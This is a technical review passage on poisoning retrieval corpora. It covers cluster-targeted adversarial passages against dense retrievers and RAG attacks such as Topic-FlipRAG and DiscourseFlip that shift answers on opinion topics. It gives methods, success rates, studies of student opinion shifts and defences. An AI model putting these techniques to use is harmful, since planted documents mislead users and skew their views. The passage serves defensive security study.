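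All of these checks examine which items a system retrieves, and none of the four studies tests them on a page edited to fool a neural ranker. A scanner that counts only the top 20 results would miss most of RELEVANT's successes, such as a page that moves from rank 98 to rank 61. But it would miss little that users see, and it would still count the few pages that reach the top ten for many of the queries in a group.

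An engine could also watch for sudden change by extending the 20-place rule of Liu and colleagues to a whole query group and flagging a page that climbs for most of the group after one edit. The usefulness of this signal would depend on the ranker. Under BERT, very few of the students' pages won every wording, so a joint rise might be a strong warning. Under the feature-based ranker, an honest rewrite could easily be flagged too. To judge the rule, an engine would need to compare how often attacks and ordinary edits cause a joint rise. Liu and colleagues provide the figure for attacks, since RELEVANT's trigger lifted every MS MARCO page for at least half of its group. The figure for ordinary edits could come from the version history of any large site.

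## Passages written for clusters of queries in dense retrieval

RELEVANT has to evaluate each edit against every query in the group. A dense retriever is simpler to attack because a passage has the same vector for every query. An attacker who has the model can therefore use the average of the group's query vectors as a single target and search for a passage whose vector is close to it.

### Why the average is the target

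Suppose a group has n queries with vectors q₁ to qₙ, and the attacker plants a passage with vector p. All these vectors have length 1, as they do in effect in a retriever that scores by cosine similarity. The passage's mean score over the group is

(1/n) Σ qᵢ · p = m · p, where m = (1/n) Σ qᵢ.

The product m · p is the length of m times the cosine of the angle between m and p. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the best possible passage points in exactly the direction of m, and its mean score is |m|, the length of m. To find that length, multiply m by itself:

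|m|² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · qⱼ.

Of the n² terms in this sum, n pair a query with itself and equal 1. The other n(n − 1) have an average of s, the mean similarity between two different queries in the group. Therefore

|m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)s.

For n = 22 and s = 0.5, which roughly match the MS MARCO groups in *Topic-FlipRAG*, |m|² is 0.523, so the ceiling on the mean score is about 0.72. For n = 40 and s = 0.7, which roughly match the PROCON groups before filtering, the ceiling is about 0.84. The ceiling depends far more on the spread of the queries than on their number. With s = 0.5, an unlimited number of queries would lower it only to 0.71.

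The formula also shows why copying one of the queries is a weaker attack. A passage with the same vector as a randomly chosen query in the group has an expected mean score of |m|², which is 0.52 in the first case instead of 0.72.

The best passage should score nearly as well on held-out queries as on known ones. If a new query's mean similarity to the known queries is also s, the passage's expected score on it is s/|m|. In the first case that is 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the known queries. If the attacker knew only one query, the best passage would score 1 on it and 0.5 on the rest of the topic. A couple of dozen sample queries are therefore almost as useful as the full list, if they are typical of the topic.

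### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling assumes p can be any vector, but the attacker has to find a text that produces it, and some vectors may have no text close to them. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted a single query's vector, their passages reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 on the public retrievers E5 and MiniLM, but only 0.83 on another, Arctic.

A high mean score doesn't guarantee a place in the results either. To enter the top ten for a query, a passage must outscore the passage in tenth place, and that threshold differs from query to query. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for each of three queries. A passage that scores 0.78 on all three enters no top ten, while one that scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50 enters two, even though its mean is lower, at 0.77. Ben-Tov and Sharif start their derivation with the number of thresholds passed, then replace it with the mean score because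 their attacker can't read the collection and so doesn't know the thresholds. They found that success on held-out queries rose along with the mean score as the attack ran.

A score that is high for one model can also be low for another. An unrelated sentence scored 0.69 on average against a query in E5 and 0.02 in MiniLM. In two examples that Ben-Tov and Sharif give for E5, the best benign passages scored between 0.85 and 0.91. A passage scoring 0.84 would rank below all of them, but it might well rank first in a model whose scores are generally lower.

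The ceiling is calculated for vectors of length 1. It doesn't apply to some retrievers that use the plain dot product, because a longer passage vector then gets a higher score for every query it points towards.

### The first attack on clusters

The idea of one passage per cluster of queries comes from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The attack aims to plant passages that surface for almost any query. It divides the queries by topic, using k-means to sort their vectors into as many clusters as there are passages to plant, and builds one passage for each cluster.

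Each passage has 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The attack starts from an ordinary passage, picks one token at random, uses the model's gradients to shortlist 100 replacements, and keeps the one that most raises the mean score on a batch of 64 queries. It repeats this 5,000 times. The attacker needs white-box access to the retriever and, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out, a complete training set of queries, which for MS MARCO means more than 530,000 queries.

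Zhong and colleagues tested on held-out queries and counted a success when at least one planted passage reached the top 20. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without human relevance labels, a single passage succeeded for 75.2% of MS MARCO queries and 50 passages succeeded for 98.6%. Against ANCE, which was trained on labelled examples, one passage never succeeded and 50 succeeded for 11.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, succeeded for at least half the queries on every retriever in the main test.

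Passages built from Natural Questions for Contriever also worked on collections the attacker had never used, with 94.1% success on questions about finance and 76.1% on a set of scientific papers. To check whether the training and test queries overlapped, Zhong and colleagues inserted only the passage for the cluster nearest each test query. Success on Natural Questions stayed at 94.2%, but on the scientific papers it fell to 28.6%. The passage for the nearest cluster is therefore usually enough for queries from the training domain, but the attack works better on queries from a distant field when all 50 passages are inserted.

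Later tests gave much lower figures. Ben-Tov and Sharif reran the attack with 100 passages aimed at general MS MARCO queries, and it put one in Contriever's top ten for only 4.4% of held-out queries and in the top 100 for 11.8%. Each of their passages had to open with a fixed harmful statement, which explains some of the fall. In an earlier test by Zhong and colleagues with ten passages, a fixed opening claim had cut success from 98.1% to 59.6%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute most of the weakness to tokens. The attack optimises a list of tokens, but a real attacker has to publish text, which the retriever may split into different tokens, and some token lists can't arise from any text. The original figures therefore apply to an attacker with more control over the tokens than someone editing a web page has.

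### Tests on a single concept

GASLITE, the attack of Ben-Tov and Sharif, discards any candidate whose tokens would change when decoded to text and tokenized again. It also computes the mean vector m once and compares each candidate with m instead of with every query. Both methods rank candidates identically, but using m takes the same time for ten queries as for ten thousand. In a one-hour test on E5, GASLITE's passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of the queries used to build it. Success fell to 7.2% when Ben-Tov and Sharif summed over queries instead, which also forced them to drop another improvement. Dropping only that improvement reduced success to 71.2%, so most of the loss comes from the slower sum, though they note that their code favours the faster method.

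The concept tests used eight nouns from MS MARCO queries, such as "Potter", "mortgage" and "vaccine", each appearing in 116 to 494 queries. The attacker received half of these queries and had white-box access to the retriever but no access to the collection. K-means divided the attacker's queries among one, five or ten planted passages, and the other half of the queries served as the test. The table shows the share of held-out queries for which a planted passage reached the top ten. The last two columns come from a harder test, with 100 passages and held-out queries on all subjects, and compare GASLITE's text with ideal vectors placed exactly at the cluster centres.

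| Retriever | Score | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages | All subjects, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
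| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With ten passages, GASLITE averaged more than 60% on the same concepts, compared with 16% for the method of Zhong and colleagues and 1% for passages filled with the attacker's sample queries.

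This is the strongest evidence that a topic attack can work on queries the attacker hasn't seen. Even when Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of test queries least similar to any query the attacker had, success was still 57% for "iPhone", down from 64%, and 59% for "mortgage", down from 72%. But every query in a group contains the same noun, so the test leaves out people who search for "Hogwarts" without typing "Potter", and the groups may be narrower than a real topic.

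The attacker may not need real queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 250 queries for each concept, and passages built from those queries sometimes did about as well as passages built from the MS MARCO sample.

They also tested a case similar to the shoe seller's. They invented a phone brand, wrote a mocking advertisement for it, and added it to MS MARCO together with 200 passages promoting real brands. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten for held-out questions about buying a phone. Ten optimised versions reached it for 76.2% of the questions, about as often as passages that mentioned the iPhone or its maker. The share for the iPhone passages fell only from 77.5% to 75.0%, so the fake brand mostly displaced other text.

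In another test, they hid ten passages already built for "Potter" in the first Harry Potter book and loaded all seven books into a chat program that retrieves text with MiniLM. The program cut the books into chunks that often mixed planted text with the original, but for 20 new questions about Harry's character, its top three results still included a planted passage 65% of the time. This was probably an easier test than a web search, because a novel rarely contains a direct answer to a question such as whether its hero is egotistic.

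### More passages or wider clusters

An attacker who can plant several passages must decide how to divide the queries among them. Suppose a topic has two subtopics of 20 queries each, with a mean similarity of 0.8 between queries in the same subtopic and 0.4 between queries in different ones. For the whole topic, s is about 0.59, and the formula gives one passage a ceiling of 0.78. With one passage per subtopic, each has a ceiling of 0.90. If legitimate passages in tenth place score around 0.85, the single passage probably fails on most queries, while the pair could succeed on most.

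Ben-Tov and Sharif's results follow this pattern. Going from one passage to ten made little difference on Contriever, where one was already enough, but raised success fivefold on the cosine version of MPNet. Ten passages never did ten times as well as one, so the gain per passage shrinks. Each passage also takes just under an hour to compute on a single graphics card and gives a defender one more item to find.

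K-means is a natural way to divide the queries. It tries to minimise the total squared distance from each cluster's centre, which for n unit vectors with mean m equals n(1 − |m|²). Reducing this total over all clusters raises the squared ceiling, |m|², averaged over all the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared several ways of dividing the queries, and k-means usually performed best. With fewer than 100 passages, a greedy method did about half a point better on some models, but it requires the score of the tenth-ranked passage for each query, and therefore access to the collection.

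They also claim that finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is likely to exist. This may be true, but their proof doesn't establish it. The proof turns the set cover problem, in which one must cover all the elements of a set with a few of the subsets on a given list, into a problem about dividing queries. But the new problem doesn't depend on which subsets are on the list, so solving it can't solve the original one.

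Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, object to k-means because its clusters can range from one query to more than 20, and they report that passages for large clusters work less well. Their method fixes the cluster size in advance. It starts each cluster with a random query, then fills the clusters in turn, always adding the remaining query with the highest average similarity to those already in the cluster. Queries left over once every cluster is full go to the cluster they resemble most.

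The formula gives some reason to doubt that cluster size is the real problem. Forty near-identical queries have a higher ceiling than ten that differ widely, so an attacker should care more about giving clusters equal spread than equal size. Filling clusters in turn may also leave the last one incoherent. With 2,000 queries and 100 passages, each cluster holds 20, and once 99 are full, the last has to take the 19 queries that remain, however little they have in common. Geng and colleagues nevertheless found that balancing cluster sizes improved their results.

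UniC-RAG assumes that the attacker has white-box access to the retriever but no access to the stored documents. Each planted text has a fixed part, written to make the language model give the answer the attacker wants, and an optimised part that raises the text's mean similarity to the queries in a cluster. The search for each new text starts from the optimised part of the previous one, which saves time. Geng and colleagues report that, in collections of millions of texts, 100 planted texts were retrieved for more than 90% of 500 to 2,000 queries and changed the answers at a similar rate.

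The attacker chose and used those queries, so the figure isn't comparable with success on held-out queries, although the attack is also meant to carry over to paraphrases and to query sets the attacker has never seen. The default test also pairs Contriever with HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one document. With fifty passages built from other questions, Zhong and colleagues had already reached the top 20 results for 100% of HotpotQA queries on Contriever. Their task was easier because they counted the top 20 and didn't need to change an answer, but a high retrieval rate on Contriever is still weak evidence for a new method of grouping queries.

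The number of documents UniC-RAG plants per query depends on how many queries share its 100 texts. Gong and colleagues list 20 planted documents per 100 queries for UniC-RAG, against 6.8 for their own *DiscourseFlip*. The figure of 20 matches UniC-RAG's smallest case, 500 queries. With 2,000 queries, UniC-RAG needs only five documents per 100, fewer than *DiscourseFlip*, but it requires much more knowledge of the retriever.

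LIAR, from *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), also plants texts meant to be retrieved for a set of similar queries. Geng and colleagues count it among the attacks that assume white-box access to the retriever. Its main measure is whether the language model produces harmful output, so a failure may come from the retriever or from the model. Tan and colleagues built the attack with one language model and one document collection, then tested it with both changed. Success on harmful requests was 33% to 38% against LLaMA-2-13B and 16% to 19% against GPT-3.5. Changing only the collection lowered success by about three points at most, so the attack depended much more on the language model than on the collection. The held-out tests of Zhong and colleagues and of Ben-Tov and Sharif measure a different kind of transfer, because they change the queries.

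### Which retrievers are harder to attack

Attack success varies widely between retrievers, from 5.0% to 99.9% in the concept tests with one passage, so a success rate means little without the model's name. Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that past tests may be biased because they often relied on Contriever, which is unusually easy to attack.

They conclude that retrievers that use the dot product are more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. With ten passages, the average is 79% for the four dot-product models and 52% for the five cosine models. But without the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product average falls to 58%. Arctic and E5, which use cosine similarity, are also easier to attack than ANCE, which uses the dot product. The two versions of MPNet are a closer comparison, at 55.6% for the dot product and 26.5% for cosine, though they also differ in training.

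When a retriever scores passages by dot product, an attacker can gain by making a passage's vector long. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages for Contriever had much longer vectors than ordinary ones, so they tried capping the length. A cap of 1.75 cut the attack's success from 99.4% to 0.6% and lowered the retriever's own top-20 accuracy from 56.7% to 53.4%. (Their printed formula has the fraction upside down and would lengthen long vectors, but the results match a cap.) They didn't adapt the attack to the cap. Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted theirs to a similar defence, a filter that removes passages with unusually long vectors, and it reached the top ten for 9.6% of held-out queries on the MS MARCO version of Contriever, compared with nearly 100% without the filter.

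Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among cosine models, those that give even unrelated texts similar vectors, as E5 does and MiniLM doesn't, were easier to attack. The ceiling formula may explain this. If unrelated queries in E5 had a mean similarity of 0.69, the figure for an unrelated sentence, one passage could average √0.69, or 0.83, over an unlimited number of them. With MiniLM's 0.02, it could average only about 0.14. Legitimate passages also score higher in E5, so 0.83 isn't enough for the top ten on most queries, but the remaining gap is much smaller than in MiniLM.

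In the table, even 100 ideally placed vectors reach only 1.3% of general queries on MiniLM, so the geometry of its embedding space limits the attack. On Arctic, ideal vectors would reach 81.1%, but GASLITE's text reaches only 18.6%. Arctic therefore resists broad attacks largely because suitable text is hard to find, and a better search method could remove much of that resistance. For single concepts, GASLITE came much closer to the ideal.

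Newer retrievers aren't clearly safer. With ten passages per concept, GASLITE averaged 53% on GTE-ModernBERT, 43% on Qwen3-Embedding and 20% on Stella, the last two of which are built on large language models.

All these attacks depend on having the model that the target system uses. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for one version of Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on the other, and never on a different family of models. GASLITE's passages transferred within some families, such as between the two versions of MPNet, but rarely beyond them. An attacker who can't identify the retriever would need a different approach, such as training a surrogate, as RELEVANT does.

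Retrievers that don't reduce a passage to one vector lack the simple target that the attack relies on. ColBERT, for example, keeps a vector for each token and adds up the best matches. Against it, 50 passages of the usual length reached the top 20 for only 11.5% of Natural Questions queries, and passages five times as long did so for 20.1%.

The attack never succeeded against BM25 in the same kind of test. When Zhong and colleagues searched for the passage with the highest mean BM25 score for a cluster, they got one token repeated, such as "what" 50 times. That word is too common to score highly. But their clusters came from general questions, which share little except common words. Queries about one person share a surname, and a passage repeating a rare surname would do much better, as term spammers have long known.

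## Topic attacks on systems that answer from retrieved documents

A planted passage can reach the top of a ranked list even if its text makes no sense to a reader. In a RAG system, the passage must also move the language model's answers towards the attacker's view, and a topic attack has to do both for many queries.

The success rates for the two requirements multiply. If a document reaches the model for 60% of the queries in a group and changes half of the resulting answers, the attack changes 30% of them. A document that rises in the ranking but stays below the cutoff does not affect the answer. RELEVANT's triggers moved the average page from about rank 98 to rank 61, while the RAG systems in the two main studies of topic attacks give the model only three or five passages. A passage that does reach the model appears alongside others, which may argue the opposite.

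Both studies concern questions of opinion, such as whether governments should regulate genetic testing. A system can't check answers to these questions against a reference work, as it could a date. Wu and Saxena (2025) add in *Epistemic Bias Injection* that every sentence of the attacker's text can be true. Accurate but one-sided passages displace passages with other views, so the answer is biased even though it contains no errors.

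### How *Topic-FlipRAG* builds a document

Gong and colleagues presented *Topic-FlipRAG* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Its attacker has a list Q of queries on a controversial topic and wants the answers to take one side, Sₜ, as often as possible. Formally, the attacker looks for the change to a document that maximises

(1/|Q|) Σ I(stance of the answer to q = Sₜ),

where I is 1 if the stances match and 0 if they don't. The attacker can't see inside the language model, so there is no gradient to follow. Gong and colleagues therefore optimise something easier. They start from a document that already argues for Sₜ, keep it on that side, and raise its mean relevance to the queries. They count on the answers to follow once the model reads the document.

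The attack has an editing stage and a trigger stage. In the first, a language model such as GPT-4o-mini lists the main points the queries share and notes which ones the document omits or barely mentions. It then works those points into the text by swapping words, rewriting sentences and adding short phrases, while keeping to the chosen side. For example, a critical review of smartwatches that covers only battery life might gain a remark about unreliable health tracking, which would make it relevant to another set of searches. When Gong and colleagues dropped the instruction to stay on one side, the documents drifted towards neutrality, which they attribute to the language model's own tendencies.

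Two limits keep the edits small. They may change at most 20% of the text, and the similarity between the old and new versions must be at least 0.85. The attack runs for five rounds and adjusts how boldly the model edits. If no version stays within the limits, the next round is more cautious. If a version passes with less than 15% of the text changed, the next round is bolder. From all the versions that pass, the attacker keeps the one with the highest mean relevance according to a public BERT ranker. (The printed filter keeps versions whose similarity is at most the threshold, which contradicts the statement of the problem and is probably a slip.)

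The trigger stage adds a string of ten tokens to the edited document. The attacker uses the gradients of the same public ranker, combined over all the queries, to find tokens that raise the document's mean relevance, and favours words that occur in the queries. The limits of the editing stage don't cover this string, and Gong and colleagues describe no test of its fluency. Their pseudocode puts the string before the document, but their formula puts it after. The position could matter a great deal, since RELEVANT's triggers were about half as successful at the end of a page as at the start.

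Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the target system and see which documents it used, but their procedure makes almost no use of this access because the public ranker guides both stages. An attacker could therefore prepare the documents without alerting the operator, and would then only have to get them into the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages that the system copies. The attack also needs little computing time. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in the *USENIX Security '25 Artifact Appendix*, published with their code, that preparing five passages for one topic on one modest graphics card takes 45 minutes for the editing stage and 75 minutes for the triggers.

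### Does the document reach the model?

The MS MARCO test used the public BERT ranker as both the attacker's tool and the system under attack. The attack raised the target passages by 521 places on average and brought 79.5% of them into the top 500 but only 18.4% into the top 50. Gong and colleagues don't report how many reached the top three, so we can't tell from this test how often the passages would have been passed to a language model.

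For the PROCON test, the table gives the ranking attack success rate (RASR), which here is how often a document rose in the ranking, and the change in the share of the top three places held by the attacker's side. The first figure in each pair is for opposing documents and the second for supporting ones. The baseline adapts PoisonedRAG, an attack on single factual questions, by putting one query from the group at the start of each document.

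| Target | *Topic-FlipRAG*: RASR | Gain in top-three share, points | Query at the start: RASR | Gain in top-three share, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, the attacker's own ranker | 79.4% / 75.0% | 44.7 / 37.0 | 39.9% / 32.8% | 18.6 / 14.0 |
| Contriever | 51.9% / 49.2% | 25.6 / 21.6 | 25.5% / 22.0% | 12.0 / 8.7 |
| ANCE | 45.7% / 42.1% | 20.1 / 20.6 | 34.1% / 25.4% | 14.9 / 9.8 |
| DPR | 42.3% / 41.8% | 18.8 / 16.4 | 31.3% / 21.3% | 14.1 / 8.3 |

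*Topic-FlipRAG* loses a third to nearly half of its RASR on retrievers it wasn't built for. The copied-query baseline, which isn't fitted to any model, loses about as much on Contriever but less on ANCE and DPR. For opposing documents, *Topic-FlipRAG*'s lead in top-three share shrinks from 26 points on the known ranker to less than five on DPR. It still leads on every retriever, while the gradient-based baselines, PAT and Collision, mostly do worse than the copied query on the unseen retrievers.

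The attack may have been easier on this collection than it would be on the web. Passages on the chosen side already held about 43% of the top three places before the attack, as expected in a set written to argue for or against each question. Gong and colleagues don't report how many passages compete on each topic. If there are only a few dozen, even the least relevant passage would need to rise only a few dozen places to reach the top.

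It is also unclear which topics the figures cover. The paper describes more than 80 topics, but the notes published with the code list 42, possibly because the paper counts the supporting and opposing sides of each topic separately. The notes give 51.9% and 25.57 points as the expected results for nine topics on society, but the paper reports the same figures with Contriever for opposing documents across the whole dataset. One of the two labels must be wrong unless the results happen to coincide.

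### Does the answer change?

Average stance variation (ASV) measures how much an answer's stance changes, on a scale from 0 to 2. With Contriever as the retriever, the attack raised ASV from about 0.24 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5 and to between 0.48 and 0.50 for Llama 3.1. The extra 0.25 is equivalent to one more answer in four moving a single step, such as from neutral to supporting, or one more in eight moving from one side to the other.

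The copied query gave 0.33 to 0.38 on the same systems, so *Topic-FlipRAG* had more than twice the effect in most cases once the background variation is subtracted. But with DPR and Llama 3.1, and opposition as the target, the copied query reached 0.43 and *Topic-FlipRAG* 0.46, a difference too small to justify two hours of computing.

Results also varied by subject. When the attacker wanted Llama 3.1 to take the opposing stance, the ASV with Contriever was 0.64 on society and culture but only 0.30 on education, up from 0.18 without an attack. Gong and colleagues don't explain the differences, which may reflect the particular questions, since each subject had so few topics.

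They also removed each stage in turn to see what it contributed.

| Version | Top three places on the attacker's side | ASV, Llama 3.1 | ASV, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.8% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Editing only | 51.1% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Trigger only | 59.4% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Both | 70.2% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Editing alone gains half as many top-three places as the trigger alone, but changes the answers almost as much. This fits Gong and colleagues' explanation that rewriting a passage around the points people ask about gives the model more to use. With Llama 3.1, editing and the trigger together change the ASV by 0.37, well above the 0.23 sum of their separate effects. With Qwen2.5, the combined change is 0.32, about the same as the 0.33 sum of the separate effects.

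The ASV figures in this test match the results for society and culture with opposition as the target, not the averages over all subjects. The test therefore probably covers only that subset. Because Llama 3.1's stance was easiest to shift there, the headline effect of 0.37 shouldn't be generalized to the attack as a whole.

### The study with 54 students

Gong and colleagues tested whether changed answers also change people's opinions. They built a small question-answering service and divided 54 college students into two equal groups, one using a clean version and the other a version with poisoned documents. Without knowing the purpose of the study, each student asked questions in three rounds on each of two topics and then rated their own position on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to a range from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support.

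The attack promoted support for people becoming vegetarian, and the average on that question was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the poisoned group. It promoted opposition to humans colonising space, and the average on that question was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the poisoned group. Each difference is about one step on the seven-point scale.

Both results went the way the attacker intended, but the evidence is weak. The students gave ratings only after using the service, so any earlier difference in opinion between the groups would look like an effect of the attack. The paper doesn't say that students were assigned to groups at random, and it gives no measure of uncertainty. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 27 would be about 0.08, and each effect would be only twice that. *FlippedRAG*, the single-query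 predecessor by Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), reported a 20% shift in users' views, which is in the same range.

### Ten documents for a whole network

*Topic-FlipRAG* targets queries that are plainly about the chosen topic, the ones an operator would guard first. *DiscourseFlip*, by Gong and colleagues, targets queries about related subjects, such as Microsoft stock for an attacker who cares about an AI bubble. The attacker may plant ten documents for a network that averages 146 related subjects, each with one test query. Each document may contain up to 500 tokens of argument and 100 tokens of changes meant to help retrieval.

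Gong and colleagues treat the choice of documents as a maximum-coverage problem. A document covers a node if the system retrieves it for that node and the answer takes the target side. The attacker wants the ten documents that together cover the most nodes. Two documents that cover 30 nodes each, with 25 in common, cover 35 together, while two that cover 20 each, with none in common, cover 40. A document that covers nodes the others miss can therefore be more useful than one that covers more nodes on its own. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which nodes each document will cover, so the attack builds its documents one at a time.

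It starts by leaving out nodes where the system's answer already takes the target side. It then links the remaining nodes in a two-layer graph. In the statistics layer, two nodes have a strong link if their queries return similar documents among the top 50 results. In the knowledge layer, a language model adds links between subjects related by cause or implication. Gong and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would get 50 results per query from a system that passes only five to its model, though a public search engine might supply a substitute. PageRank, which scores well-connected nodes highly, identifies the central subjects, and two rounds of clustering divide the graph into small sets.

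An agent (a language model that runs in a loop and chooses its own next step) drafts a document for the most central set that no earlier document covers. A substitute model answers the test queries using only the draft, and another model judges whether the answers take the target side. The agent revises the draft until it works for the central nodes, then tries to extend it to a neighbouring set, returning to the previous version if the results get worse. Changes to help the document get retrieved come last.

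This loop measures persuasion under easier conditions than the real system, where the model receives the draft alongside four other passages. It also never checks whether the target would retrieve the draft.

### Results across the network

The table shows results when Llama 3.1 writes the answers. RASR here is the share of queries for which at least one planted document reached the top five, and coverage is the share of nodes whose answers moved towards the target.

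| Retriever and target side | *DiscourseFlip*: RASR | Coverage | *Topic-FlipRAG*: RASR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, supporting | 44.5% | 27.1% | 20.4% | 13.2% |
| BGE, opposing | 38.6% | 32.5% | 24.1% | 20.3% |
| DPR, supporting | 23.3% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| DPR, opposing | 21.0% | 17.3% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, supporting | 16.3% | 12.1% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, opposing | 13.4% | 13.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

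The coverage figures for *Topic-FlipRAG* with BGE come from the paper's breakdown by subject, because the lower figures in the main results (8.97% and 12.77%) are probably mistakes. Using the breakdown, *DiscourseFlip* covers about twice as many nodes as *Topic-FlipRAG* when it promotes support and 1.6 times as many when it promotes opposition. Using the main results, it would cover about three times and two and a half times as many.

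The choice of retriever affects the results more than the choice of attack. *Topic-FlipRAG* reached the top five for 20% to 24% of queries with BGE but only about 1% with Qwen3-Embedding. Its coverage with Qwen3-Embedding was still about 4.5%, most of which must be noise. If *DiscourseFlip* has a similar amount of noise, it actually changed perhaps 8% to 10% of the answers on that retriever. An operator who replaced BGE with Qwen3-Embedding would have cut the attack's effect by more than half without any defence aimed at it.

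*Topic-FlipRAG* probably performed worse because it split the nodes among its ten documents at random. Gong and colleagues tested *DiscourseFlip* with one part removed at a time. Without the statistics layer, which groups nodes that return similar documents, its RASR on political topics fell from 33.4% to 24.4%. That is close to the 22.8% that *Topic-FlipRAG* scored on politics with opposition as the target. A large part of the gap between the two attacks may therefore come from how they divide up the queries, and *Topic-FlipRAG*, the older attack, could have used the same grouping step.

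Removing the final changes for retrieval cut RASR from 34.3% to 16.1%. Removing the knowledge layer left RASR unchanged, but the stance of the answers moved less, with ASV falling from 30.0% to 24.2%. The coverage and ASV values in this ablation are reliable at most for comparisons within it, because the full attack's coverage on politics is 52.6% in the ablation but 27.7% in the breakdown by subject, with the same RASR in both.

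The test system also favoured the attacker in two ways, so the results may not carry over to deployed products. Its instructions required the model to treat the retrieved text as absolute truth, even where that text conflicted with what the model had learned in training. And both answering models were "abliterated" versions, which other developers had altered so that they rarely refuse. A commercial assistant with ordinary instructions and intact refusals might hedge or mention opposing views where these models repeated the planted argument. Gong and colleagues didn't run the attack on an unaltered model for comparison.

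Giving the model more passages to read doesn't weaken the attack much. As the number of passages rose from one to nine, RASR rose from 17.0% to 41.8%. ASV, which reflects the effect on the answers, peaked at 20.4% with seven passages and fell to 18.0% with nine. Planting more documents strengthens the attack, with diminishing returns. ASV rose from 13.8% with five planted documents to 25.4% with 15 and 28.6% with 20.

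### The study with 81 students

*DiscourseFlip* asked for opinions both before and after participants used the system, which corrected the main weakness of the earlier study. Gong and colleagues randomly assigned 81 students to three groups. The topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James, with four rounds of questions on each. Group A used a clean system and group B a poisoned one, and both rated their opinions. Group C also used the poisoned system, but judged whether someone had manipulated the answers.

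Opinions in group A stayed largely stable. In group B, 51.9% of the students moved towards the attacker's side, and the average shift was 22.6% on Biden and 23.7% on James. Gong and colleagues don't specify whether these averages cover the whole group or only the students who moved. If they cover only those who moved, the average shift for the whole group could be about half as large.

The paper describes the attack as well hidden, because in more than 85% of the judgements in group C, students either called the answers normal or named the wrong target. But a student who named the wrong target still suspected something.

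| Judgement in group C | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated, and named the real target | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Manipulated, but named something else | 51.9% | 40.7% |
| Normal | 25.9% | 51.9% |

About three quarters of the group thought the answers on Biden were manipulated, and nearly half thought the same of those on James. The students were much less likely to identify the attack's purpose than to notice manipulation. They had been asked to look for manipulation, which may have made them suspicious of any answer. No group did the same task with the clean system, so it is unclear how many would have suspected honest answers.

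### Filters that look for odd text

*Topic-FlipRAG* and *DiscourseFlip* both test perplexity filters, which remove documents that a language model rates as improbable text. The filters work against attacks that leave strings of unnatural words. Collision stood out most in the *Topic-FlipRAG* tests, and UniC-RAG in the *DiscourseFlip* tests. The two papers' own attack documents overlapped heavily with clean ones, as did documents that opened with a copied query. A threshold strict enough to catch these attacks would also remove many clean documents, though neither paper reports the share of attacks caught or clean documents lost at any threshold. It is a little surprising that *Topic-FlipRAG*'s unchecked trigger doesn't stand out, but it is only ten tokens long, and perplexity is averaged over the whole passage.

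Random masking hides some of the words in a text before the retriever turns it into a vector, and averages the results over three masked copies. This should lower a score that depends on a few particular words. Gong and colleagues report that *Topic-FlipRAG* kept a RASR above 55% when the system masked less than 30% of the words, and that heavier masking hurt ordinary retrieval as well. They don't name the retriever in this test. The undefended attack reached only 51.9% with Contriever, so the defended figure must come from a retriever that is easier to attack, and how much masking weakens the attack remains unknown. In the later tests, masking substantially weakened *Topic-FlipRAG* and the other baselines but hardly affected *DiscourseFlip*, which spreads its relevance over the whole text.

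### Changing the query or the ranking

An operator can also rewrite each query before the search, or reorder the results afterwards. *Topic-FlipRAG* tested reordering by retrieving with Contriever and re-ranking with DPR, on the theory that an attack fitted to one model would fail on another. RASR fell only slightly, which isn't surprising because the attack was fitted to neither model and already reached 42% against DPR alone.

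GRADA, a re-ranking method tested in *DiscourseFlip*, starts with about twice as many candidate documents as the model will read and lowers the rank of any that match the query closely but have little in common with the other candidates. The table shows the effects of GRADA and of paraphrasing the queries. The starting values differ, apparently because the paraphrasing test covers politics and the GRADA test covers sport.

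| Attack | Paraphrasing: RASR | ASV | GRADA: RASR | ASV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiscourseFlip* | 33.4% → 29.0% | 19.1% → 14.6% | 62.6% → 41.2% | 42.6% → 30.7% |
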